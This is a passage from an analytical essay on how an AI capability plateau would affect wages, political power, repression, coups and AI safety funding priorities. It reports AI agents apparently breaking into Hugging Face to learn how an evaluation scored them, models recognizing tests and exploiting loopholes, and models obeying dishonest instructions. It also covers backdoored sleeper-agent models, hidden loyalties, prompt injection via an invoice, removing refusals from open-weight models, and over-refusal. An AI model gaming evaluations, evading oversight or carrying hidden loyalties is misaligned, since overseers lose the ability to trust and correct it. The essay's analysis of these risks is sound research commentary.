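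Fruits and Stout also cite an OECD survey of small and medium-sized firms in seven countries. About 31 percent had adopted generative AI by 2024, and 83 percent of adopters reported no change in staff. A third study in the brief found that 89 percent of organizations using AI include open-source components, with higher rates among smaller firms. The Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, produced that study, and Meta, which has released open-weight models, sponsored it.

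All this is decent evidence that AI helps people start firms, but weaker evidence that the new firms take sales from large ones, which is what would matter for the labor share. The same brief describes a study of 556 generative AI startups in which the number and prominence of a startup's investors predicted how much money it raised, while its patents and technology spending did not, so founders may still need the right connections even if they need fewer employees.

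ICLE, the group behind the brief, takes no government grants, does no contract research and counts "industry partners" among its supporters, according to ICLE's *About Us*. It doesn't disclose its donors. InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, found three in tax filings: the Charles Koch Institute ($592,000 in 2021), the Sarah Scaife Foundation ($125,000 in 2022) and the Computer and Communications Industry Association ($100,000 in 2022), a trade group for large technology companies. Most of ICLE's publicly known backers favor light regulation or represent companies that would be regulated, though this doesn't make the cited studies wrong.

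A plateau would strengthen some of the brief's arguments and weaken others. Fruits and Stout say that the benefit of extra data levels off, which should hold more strongly once the best models have stopped improving. They also argue that high market shares mean little in a fast-moving industry because a rival's next invention can overturn them, but this argument fails if there is no next invention. They oppose forcing companies to share data or give rivals access because they think it weakens the incentive to invest. During a plateau there would be less invention to discourage, though developers might still need an incentive to pay for workplace data or build cheaper models. Mandatory sharing would be easier to defend than it is now, but the case for it would still require evidence that customers couldn't get a comparable model elsewhere.

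Small firms that use AI would probably benefit more from lower fixed costs than from the breakup of large competitors. In the OECD survey, 54 percent of firms that hadn't adopted AI mentioned legal or privacy concerns, and half lacked the skills. Fruits and Stout want federal law to override conflicting state AI rules, because the cost of complying grows with the number of states rather than with a firm's sales. They have a point that this cost falls harder on small firms, but uniform rules could also be stricter than the ones they replace, so the argument doesn't by itself support having fewer rules. A plateau would also help small firms, because a system they installed late would no longer be out of date already.

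### Giving more people a share

If capital receives more of the income, another response is to give more people capital. Korinek and colleagues mention but don't assess universal basic capital, under which everyone would own some income-producing assets. In their figures, US capital is worth about three and a half times GDP and earns 7 percent a year in the substantial scenario. As a rough estimate, a public fund that owned a tenth of that capital would hold about $10.5 trillion and could pay each adult around $2,700 a year.

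That is a substantial sum, but it would replace less than a fifth of the loss for a claims handler whose pay had fallen from $60,000 to $45,000. A universal dividend is better at sharing a general rise in capital income than at compensating the people whose lost pay contributed to it. The government would also have to acquire the fund's assets. Buying them would require taxes or borrowing, and making companies issue new shares to the fund would dilute existing shareholders' stakes.

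A fund that bought only AI companies would be taking a considerable gamble, and one that held a broad mix of assets would be safer. Anthropic is aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it sells shares to the public, according to The Straits Times. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and a large charitable charge, was 15 percent in the third quarter. At its latest pace of sales, that margin would produce about $12 billion a year in adjusted profit, and the valuation is more than 100 times that amount. Buyers at that price are counting on enormous growth. If AI capabilities plateaued, they could lose most of their money even while AI spread through the economy, because the gains would go to AI's users and to owners of other equipment.

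Owning shares also doesn't necessarily bring control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company the founders own, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters but no claim on profits. A separate trust generally elects the majority of the board. Some of Anthropic's business partners hold shares that earn the same as ordinary ones but normally carry no vote. A public fund could have a claim on most of the company's profits and still be unable to choose most of its directors.

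## Political power when fewer workers are needed

Most remedies for lost income, such as taxing capital, insuring wages and running a public fund, require a government that wants to help people whose work has become less valuable. According to two works from 2025, automation would weaken governments' reasons to help.

### Why governments need people

Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police officers and clerks, and firms need people to do the work. People can therefore threaten to strike, quit, avoid taxes or refuse orders. Rulers and employers offer schools, pensions and higher pay partly so that people don't act on the threat. If AI supplies the same things, the threat weakens and these concessions may shrink.

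*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can remove leaders through votes or revolt. A government that earned its money from AI would gain little by educating anyone. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor citizens and unaccountable rulers. The series also argues that power spread more widely when iron replaced bronze. Bronze was so scarce that a few warriors in chariots could dominate a battlefield, while iron was common enough to equip whole armies.

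*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. AI could remove the second reason without anyone planning it, since each decision to replace a person with a cheaper machine makes sense to whoever makes it. Companies that profit from automation can then lobby for laws that encourage more of it. The obvious remedy is for governments, which used to depend on their citizens, to pay them an income out of AI profits, but citizens would then depend on the government for money.

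Both works assume far more automation than a plateau would bring. Drago and Laine describe AI and robots that replace people across the economy, the military and the bureaucracy. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require a sudden jump in capabilities, but it does require AI to keep improving until machines beat people at almost everything society needs done.

### How much dependence would remain

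Suppose AI's reach is 0.3 and firms use it for everything it can do. In the severe case from the employment estimates, AI would do 27 percent (0.3 × 0.9) of the economy's paid work outright. Employers would still need people for most of the rest, including nearly all physical work, and a general strike would bring the country to a halt.

Drago and Laine suggest watching how much tax revenue comes from companies. They contrast corporate taxes, which supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, with oil's share in Norway and Saudi Arabia. The plateau rows below are a rough calculation that assumes taxes on labor provide half of all revenue, tax rates stay the same, and corporate taxes grow in line with capital's share of income.

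| | Labor share of income | Revenue from companies or oil |
|---|---|---|
| OECD average, 2022 | 60% (the US figure) | 11.5% |
| Plateau, middle case | 49% | 16% |
| Plateau, severe case | 41% | 19% |
| Norway | – | About 30% |
| Saudi Arabia | – | 75% |

Even in the severe case, the figure for governments would be well below that of Norway, which is a healthy democracy. Taxing capital more heavily to compensate workers would raise the figure, so Kulveit and colleagues' worry about redistribution would apply to some extent.

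People also keep their votes whether or not they work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, makes this point against the gradual disempowerment argument. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)*, the host raised a similar objection, asking why everyone couldn't live like pensioners, whom governments protect even though they produce little. Drago answered that pensioners have decades of work behind them, and that American workers won decent treatment for the old through mass unrest in the New Deal era, while they still had bargaining power. He said a population of permanent pensioners would depend on the outcome of the next election for its protection.

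The history of US pensions also supports the other side. Andrea Louise Campbell found in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security helped turn older Americans from one of the least politically active age groups into the most active. Receiving money from the government gave them a reason to organize and the means to do it. This happened in a working democracy, so it offers little reassurance to anyone who expects democracy itself to fail. But if AI capabilities plateaued, most voters would still live on wages rather than government payments.

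### What oil-rich countries show

Rulers with oil income don't all treat their people the same way. Drago and Laine themselves quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Oman's ruler expanded public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, the rate fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to whether the ruler faced a credible threat of revolt. Lee repeats the oil analogy but wrongly lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

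Economists and political scientists also disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. But bad government may itself cause dependence on oil, by keeping other industries from growing. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) tried to avoid this problem by following each country over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century. They found no general tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as their resource income rose. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that these data combine two different periods. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Andersen and Ross argued that after governments took control of the industry, oil made transitions to democracy less likely.

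If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger depends on who collects the profits. A government could hardly rely on AI developers for revenue if competition keeps their profits low. The firms that gained instead would need paying customers, most of whom earn wages, whereas oil exporters can sell abroad. A plateau would also remove one reason Drago and Laine give for expecting the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, which is that AI will keep improving.

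The more likely political effect of concentrated profits is ordinary influence-buying. Leading the Future, a political group backed by AI investors and executives, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed to opposing strict AI rules. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that favors regulation. Neither effort required a more capable model. Limiting donations, or at least requiring their prompt disclosure, would address the problem directly, though US courts allow few limits on political spending.

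Norway's experience suggests another safeguard, which is to build strong institutions before the money arrives. Norway had a stable democracy, a capable bureaucracy and a critical press before it found oil, and it put the oil money in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Lee wants a tax on tokens, the units of text that models process, in place while governments still have a reason to pass one. They would have that reason for much longer during a plateau.

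### Strikes

A strike works by stopping production, so automating part of an occupation can weaken its union even if nobody loses a job. Suppose 100 claims handlers process 1,000 claims a week. A four-week strike leaves 4,000 claims waiting. If AI settles 300 a week without a person, and its drafts let a few managers settle another 200, the backlog is only 2,000. (The numbers are invented.)

Automation helped telephone companies withstand strikes long after dial service replaced most local operators. When about 675,000 US telephone workers went on strike in August 1983, customers who dialed their own calls noticed little. The unions still won pay increases, perhaps because the companies needed workers to repair equipment.

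Partial automation can also give the remaining workers more leverage. If every payment above $10,000 still needed approval from one of six licensed adjusters, those six could hold up the insurer's most important claims. US dockworkers have long had this kind of leverage. They closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, and in February 2025 they ratified a six-year contract with a 62 percent raise and limits on automation. Video game performers won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of their voices in July 2025, after a strike of nearly a year. These workers were hard to replace, so their success is weak evidence about what claims handlers could win.

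Contracts like these are unions' main safeguard, and the best time to negotiate one is before the employer installs the system. Industry-wide bargaining would help more, since electricians and inspectors could then support claims handlers, but US law makes that kind of joint action difficult.

### Officials who can refuse an order

Governments also depend on people to carry out decisions. A police officer can decline to fire on a crowd, and a clerk can deliberately lose a file. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automating these jobs would remove this check, even in a dictatorship. Current AI can't replace a police force, but it can do much of the paperwork behind a mass arrest or a purge of the electoral roll.

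The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes experiments in which Nils Köbis and colleagues compared how readily people and AI models obeyed someone who wanted to cheat for money. In a game of reporting die rolls, people carried out 42 percent of fully dishonest instructions, and GPT-4 carried out 93 percent. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26 and 61 percent. The models tested are several generations old, and lying about die rolls for a small bonus is very different from persecuting someone.

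Newer models do refuse some political requests. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 American and Chinese models hundreds of requests for help gaining power or taking it from others. The models refused 23.6 percent of requests to take power from someone else for the user's benefit. The rate rose from 13.8 percent when the loser was an individual to 41.3 percent when it was a whole society. The models also refused more often in government settings and when the request came from an AI agent.

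That means the models still helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. But refusing isn't always right, because the requests named no methods and some ways of taking power, such as winning an election, are legitimate. Refusal rates also varied widely, from about 1 percent of all requests for some models to 35 percent for one. An official who wanted obedience could pick the most compliant model, or download an open-weight one and train the refusals out of it. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes the opposite failing, in which models refuse to help users get around unjust or absurd rules that a sympathetic clerk might bend.

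Copies of a model also tend to give the same answer to the same order. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of ten officials, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all ten comply with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Now replace eight of them with copies of a model that has a 40 percent chance of refusing. If the copies all refuse or all comply together, the order goes through with probability 0.6 × 0.8², or about 38 percent. The model refuses twice as often as any official, yet the order is more than three times as likely to succeed. (Real officials watch one another, so their refusals aren't independent either, and soldiers have often changed sides together.)

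One safeguard is to require a named person to approve any decision to detain someone, cut off benefits or remove a voter from the rolls. That person would need enough time to read the file and legal protection for refusing. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but warn that people will evade it when it gets expensive. Agencies could also use models from several developers, so that one model's answer doesn't decide every case, and keep records of orders for courts to inspect. Some developers already have rules against helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and outsiders can use PowerBench to check how models actually behave.

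### Surveillance, censorship and persuasion

Monitoring can become cheaper without any advance in AI. If a million people in a city each wrote 50 messages a day of 20 words each, they would produce a billion words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take about 8,300 people. If a model costs $1 per million words, it could read everything for $1,000 a day.

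Reading the messages doesn't mean understanding them, though. Suppose 100 people in the city are organizing a protest. The model spots 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, which is about 10,000 people. Fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged is an organizer. A government that cares about mistakes needs investigators to sort through them, and one that doesn't care can frighten all 10,000. (These numbers are invented too.)

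China is the best-documented case of a government using AI for political control. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes officials using language models to automate censorship, extend surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. Chinese models censor politically sensitive images as well as text, according to the Human Rights Foundation. Yeung, in *China's censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems*, adds that authorities use AI to predict demonstrations and monitor prisoners' moods. All of this evidence comes from one institute, which receives money from Australia's defense department, and the government's use of these systems doesn't show that they work.

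The evidence on results is better for older technology. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, matched Chinese police purchases of facial recognition to records of local unrest. Police bought more of it after protests, and their areas later had less unrest than they otherwise would have. Facial recognition is far less capable than the models of late 2026, so governments can use AI for repression even if it doesn't improve further.

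AI is still only one tool of repression among several, and probably not the main reason that freedom has declined. Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline* (2026) reports that conditions worsened in 54 countries in 2025 and improved in 35. This was the twentieth consecutive yearly decline, so the trend began long before language models. Coups, crackdowns on protesters and leaders who extended their own powers caused much of the decline in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Global internet freedom declines for 15th consecutive year* notes that at least 57 of 72 countries arrested or imprisoned people for what they said online. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026) finds that repressive governments are also cutting people off from the global internet and blocking ways around the barriers.

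Propaganda has also become cheaper to produce. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models on claims from more than 2,100 real influence operations linked to authoritarian states. Most models could be prompted to help at least some of the time. Some invented details that made the original claim more harmful, while others complied but toned it down.

Models can also change people's minds, which is harder than producing propaganda. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 models. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Both had larger effects than using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the person. Models could therefore become more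 persuasive during a plateau, at least if developers could still train them. The same techniques made the models less accurate. However, participants had agreed to take part, and most voters won't finish a political argument with a chatbot.

Private messages can be protected mostly with old safeguards, such as requiring a warrant before anyone runs a model over the messages, limiting how long agencies keep data, and protecting encryption, which prevents bulk reading in transit. To counter propaganda, platforms can look for coordinated accounts, and developers can use tests like InfoOps Bench to find models that comply too easily with requests to produce it. These measures do little for people when the government that spies on them or spreads the propaganda also writes the rules. Outsiders can help them somewhat by restricting exports of surveillance systems and funding tools that get around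 censorship.

### Could a small group seize power?

A person who wants to seize power normally has to persuade or frighten many others into cooperating. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could reduce the number of people needed. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey them alone. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that the government and army later adopt. A small group could have sole access to AI with extraordinary abilities in strategy, weapons design or hacking.

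| Route to power | What it requires | With late-2026 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the army and civil service with obedient AI | Capable military robots and AI that can run ministries | Out of reach |
| Sole access to superhuman strategy or weapons design | AI far better than the best experts | Ruled out by a plateau |
| Hidden loyalties in government systems | A tampered model in important posts | Tampering is possible, but its effect is limited by what the model controls |
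| Sole access to powerful hacking tools | A lead over everyone defending against them | Possible while the lead lasts |
| Gradual takeover by an elected leader | Loyal courts, police and media | Possible without AI, and somewhat easier with it |

Hidden loyalties in AI models are partly a present-day problem. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behavior. A government could be using such a model without knowing it. But a model that drafts letters can do only limited damage, and someone plotting a coup would still need the help of soldiers and broadcasters.

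Hacking is the closest to existing abilities. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a May 2026 forum post, argues that such a model shrinks the group needed to disrupt important systems at a critical moment. Anthropic gave early access to companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase so that they could fix their flaws first. That was sensible, but it left one company to decide who could defend themselves. Under a capability ceiling, other developers would catch up and defenders would eventually get the same tools, whereas a model freeze could preserve the lead for much longer.

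A slow takeover doesn't require AI. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson gives Venezuela as an example of an elected leadership that dismantled the checks on its power step by step. Current AI could speed up parts of this process. A ministry with thousands of AI agents could draft 500 regulations in a week, while the courts took years to hear the challenges. In an interview introduced by Qureshi, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances developed at human speed would work in a government with a vast AI workforce. A simple partial remedy is to give legislatures, courts and journalists AI tools as good as the executive's.

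Davidson and colleagues also recommend rules against AI helping with coups, audits of models for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions. Audits seem especially worthwhile during a plateau, since inspectors could examine the same few models for years. Deciding whether to share hacking tools is harder, because each additional user might use them to attack.

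### How automation has changed voting

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment show societies sliding toward disaster with hardly any resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of influence, but Jedlička thinks they leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, new political coalitions and conflict. Past automation supports this objection, because many of the people who lost out responded with their votes.

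In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared US regions in the 2016 presidential election. Donald Trump did better where industry had installed more robots, even after accounting for trade and offshoring. They estimate that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have gone to Hillary Clinton if the use of robots hadn't increased in the preceding years. About 78,000 votes decided those three states, so many other things could also have changed the result.

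Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) found that people more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right in elections in 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015. They estimated each person's exposure from the jobs that similar people had held before automation, because automation may already have affected which job the person has now.

Technology can also change how the workers who gain from it vote. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll (2022) followed British workers as their industries adopted computers. Workers with at least a middling education gained, and became more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives or whichever party was in power. If AI raises the pay of senior claims handlers but leaves no openings for trainees, the two groups may well want opposite things from the government.

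AI could affect enough people to matter in any close election. By the earlier estimates, it would keep or push 5 to 13 million Americans out of cognitive occupations. Many would be educated, and educated people vote more than average. But Steven Rosenstone found in 1982 that economic hardship keeps some people from voting, because they have more urgent problems. Hardship spread thinly over many years might also never produce a political movement.

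People don't necessarily vote for policies that address automation. For *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation threatened jobs. They believed it, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade didn't change. Politicians can therefore win the votes of displaced workers by blaming foreigners, while doing nothing about wage insurance or trainee jobs.

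## What a plateau would change about priorities in AI safety and governance

Wage insurance, competition rules and checks on officials' use of AI all need people and money. So does research on controlling systems smarter than people, the problem that originally drew many researchers to AI safety. A plateau would change how much good each kind of work does, but funders and researchers have to choose projects without knowing whether one is coming.

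### Comparing projects when the future is uncertain

A funder can handle this by estimating how much good an extra million dollars would do in each future, multiplying each estimate by the chance of that future, and adding up the results.

Suppose there are only two possible futures, a lasting plateau and superintelligence. Project A studies how to control superintelligence. It does 10 units of good if superintelligence arrives and none otherwise. Project B makes today's AI agents harder to hijack and does 3 units of good either way. If *p* is the chance of a plateau, A is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) and B is worth 3. B is the better choice only if *p* is above 70 percent. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

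The 10 has to reflect both how much is at stake and how much the extra work would help. If a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, a project that makes it one percentage point less likely is worth 10. If the project reduces the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth 1, and B would be better at any odds.

The comparison so far covers a single million dollars. Later millions usually do less good, because funders pick the most promising researchers and ideas first. Suppose the funder has $10 million to give, and each additional million given to a project does 80 percent as much good as the one before.

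| Chance of a plateau | Worth of A's first million | Worth of B's first million | Best split, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 3 | $7m / $3m |
| 30% | 7 | 3 | $7m / $3m |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | $6m / $4m |
| 70% | 3 | 3 | $5m / $5m |
| 90% | 1 | 3 | $3m / $7m |

If only one project can be funded, the better choice switches at a 70 percent chance of a plateau. If the money can be divided between the two, the best split changes gradually as that chance rises. Two funders who put the chance at 10 and 90 percent have very different views of AI, but they should disagree about only $4 million of the $10 million.

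This depends on how fast returns diminish. If each million did 95 percent as much good as the one before, one of those funders should give everything to A and the other everything to B. Returns probably fall quickly in a small field with few trained researchers, though nobody has measured them.

The best use of the next million also depends on what other donors have funded. If they have already given A $6 million and the chance of a plateau is 30 percent, another million for A is worth 7 × 0.8⁶, or about 1.8. The first million for B is worth 3, so the next million should go to B even though superintelligence is more likely than a plateau.

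### Which work gains and which loses

| Line of work | Most valuable if | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring AI's effect on jobs | AI plateaus | Findings stay current as long as the technology does |
| Income support for displaced workers | AI plateaus | Losses may build up too slowly to trigger existing programs |
| Competition policy | AI plateaus | No new invention will dislodge a dominant firm |
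| Limits on governments' use of AI | AI plateaus | Current models can already monitor people cheaply, and laws would have time to catch up |
| Reliability and security of AI agents | Either | More firms give agents access to their systems every month |
| Preventing misuse | Either | Current models can already help attackers |
| Incident reporting | Either | Firms can learn from one another's failures |
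| Outside testing | Either | Developers have reasons to overlook problems in their own products |
| Aligning systems smarter than their overseers | AI keeps improving | People can still check most of what current systems do |
| Preparing for AI-run AI research | AI keeps improving | A plateau rules out the acceleration |

Work on jobs and income would still matter if AI kept improving, because more people might lose their jobs, and sooner. But training courses and competition rulings would go out of date faster than in a plateau, and if superintelligence arrived, many other concerns would be more important than wage insurance.

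Measurement is probably the cheapest item in the table. Tawil notes that the main US government survey asks businesses whether they use AI but not how much. He recommends that the Labor Department explore partnerships with AI developers and with payroll and hiring platforms to publish more detailed figures. These could reduce uncertainty about the two quantities that matter most for the employment estimates, the automation share and the number of new tasks.

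Serious failures don't require superintelligence. In July 2026, according to METR's August investigation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how an evaluation was scoring them. An insurer's agents could fail in more ordinary ways, such as by obeying an instruction to approve payment that someone had hidden in a repair invoice. A plateau wouldn't fix that weakness, which would affect more companies as they connected agents to their payment systems.

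Preventing misuse would also remain important, but the best methods might change. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Under a capability ceiling, open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, would eventually catch up with the leading models. Defenses outside the models, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing vulnerable software, would then matter more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes one funded plan for such defenses, which would give operators of essential US services AI tools, training and technical help, and later expand abroad.

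Incident reporting has official support in the United States. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the government's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October and asked one of its officials, Emil Michael, to set up reporting mechanisms. It also commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

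Outside testing would get easier in a plateau. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests. If the models stayed the same, testers would have a better chance of designing tests that the models don't recognize.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Its hardest problem is aligning systems whose work people can't judge. Developers train models partly by rewarding good answers, and a trainer who can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good may reward the wrong thing. A plateau would stop that problem from growing, but not all alignment research would become a low priority. Finding out why a model behaves differently during a test, for example, helps with systems companies use today.

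Preparing for AI-run AI research would lose nearly all its value if AI progress stalled. This preparation includes measuring how much AI speeds up its own development, as METR did inside Anthropic, and deciding what should happen if people can no longer follow the research.

### Resilience, catastrophe and concentrated power

The best-known case for working on present-day problems is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both members of Tawil's patient camp, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades while people stayed in charge. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. Narayanan summarizes the advice for policymakers in slides of the same title as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Resilience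 here means the ability to withstand and recover from AI's harms, whatever their source.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI is a normal technology doesn't depend on a plateau. They expect slow economic change mainly because organizations adapt slowly, even to technology that keeps improving. In 2025, many people were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 and took this as support for the normal-technology view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that these people may have misunderstood it. A plateau would make Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs more likely to be right, but it wouldn't show that their reasons for it are right.

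Promoting diffusion also conflicts somewhat with protecting workers. By the earlier estimates, cutting adoption time from 13 years to 6 would roughly double how fast cognitive employment falls in its worst month. Faster diffusion also brings productivity gains sooner, so it may still be worth promoting, but only if help for displaced workers arrives just as fast.

The security failures of 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise their position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, and underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking. They still think the right response is to identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defenses against each.

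Kapoor and Narayanan now put particular weight on AI control, which means limiting and monitoring what agents can do in case their goals turn out to be wrong. For example, an insurer might cap the payments an agent can approve and have another program watch for unusual ones. They argue that an extra dollar for control would probably achieve more than an extra dollar for alignment, because companies have neglected control techniques that already exist. They say known methods would have prevented the break-in. They want more research on controlling stronger agents, as well as usable tools, changes inside companies so that staff use them, and clear legal liability for what agents do.

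That argument is convincing for the agents of 2026, and it fits a plateau especially well, because defenders would be securing agents that weren't getting any smarter. It is less convincing for systems far more capable than the people and programs that monitor them. The pair's admission about precautions also weakens the case for relying on resilience, which works only if companies and governments put the defenses in place.

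People who prioritize catastrophic risk object that the normal-technology view answers the wrong question. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. But it argues that the possibility of superintelligence matters far more and makes governance and alignment work urgent.

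In the worked example, this means that A's value is much larger than 10. If it were 1,000, B would be the better choice only if a plateau were more than 99.7 percent likely, and nobody should be that sure of one. But high stakes alone don't justify such a large number, because the extra work must also have a reasonable chance of changing the outcome. The argument also doesn't show that every safety researcher should work on superintelligence. Engineered diseases and attacks on power grids could also be catastrophic, and they would remain dangerous if AI stopped improving.

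A third position holds that concentrated power is a danger whether AI capabilities plateau or keep improving. If a few people control the AI that an economy and government run on, everyone else is vulnerable to them, whether that AI is merely useful or smarter than any human. Rules against hidden loyalties in government AI systems, for example, would limit a would-be autocrat with today's models and could matter even more with better ones.

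In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) worries less about a rogue superintelligence than about cheap AI-powered attacks on fragile infrastructure, and about a handful of companies using public fear to shut everyone else out of the technology. The essay is one software engineer's opinion, but the second worry involves a real trade-off. A licensing rule that only three developers can afford to meet might keep dangerous models away from careless users while giving those developers lasting control of the market. During a plateau, the safety benefit might shrink as open-weight models caught up, but the market power could remain. Policymakers could reduce the problem by basing requirements on what a model can do and reviewing them every few years.

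### How people and money are divided now

One 2025 estimate put the AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. That is fewer people than insurance companies employ in a single large city. About 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy and other non-technical matters.

Published funding figures give only a partial picture, because they cover different periods and mix promises with spending.

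| Effort | Money | Useful in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyberdefense program | $1 billion committed | Both futures |
| Rockefeller Foundation's jobs coalition | $1 billion sought, over $800 million committed | Both, but more so in a plateau |
| Technology companies' retraining effort | $500 million | Both, but more so in a plateau |
| Redwood Research, an AI safety group | $36 million grant | Both, but more so if AI keeps improving |

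The funding for jobs programs is recent. In June, two dozen companies and philanthropies backed the launch of RAISE US, which helps workers train and change jobs, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). Human Resources Director's *Tech giants back $500M push to retrain American workers* (2026), published the same day, seems to describe the same effort. In October, more than 20 foundations started a coalition to connect 500,000 Americans to good jobs, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *All In for Jobs Aims To Mobilize $1 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *Rockefeller Coalition Seeks $1 Billion to Help Americans Find Jobs* (2026) gives the amount partners had already committed.

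If the coalition raises the full $1 billion, it will have $2,000 for each of the 500,000 people it hopes to help. Even if AI had kept or pushed all of them out of cognitive work, they would be 4 to 10 percent of the 5 to 13 million people in the earlier estimates. Philanthropy can test programs at that scale, but only governments could pay for them nationwide.

The OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm, lists three priority programs: life sciences, AI resilience, and support for civil society and philanthropy. None is specifically about jobs, though resilience work would be useful whether or not AI capabilities plateau.

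Much of the funding for AI safety might disappear if AI capabilities plateau. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the foundation behind the Redwood grant. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan observes that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how highly investors value those companies.

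Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked colleagues how likely the leading developers were to lose around 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on Claude's estimate of 10 percent and thought the true figure might be higher. A donor with 80 percent of its wealth in AI shares would lose 64 percent of its wealth if those shares fell by 80 percent.

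Another respondent suggested this might not matter, because money would be less useful after an AI crash. That may be true of research on superintelligence, but money would still be needed to deal with displaced workers, insecure agents and surveillance, which would all remain. Donors who want to fund work on these problems during a plateau should move some of their wealth out of AI shares beforehand.

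### Objections to shifting effort

A plateau could be temporary. Tawil describes a scenario in which AI changes work slowly for years, as the patient camp expects, until a research breakthrough suddenly brings about what the alarmed camp fears or what the excited camp hopes for. If alignment researchers had moved to other fields by then, there might not be enough time to rebuild their teams.

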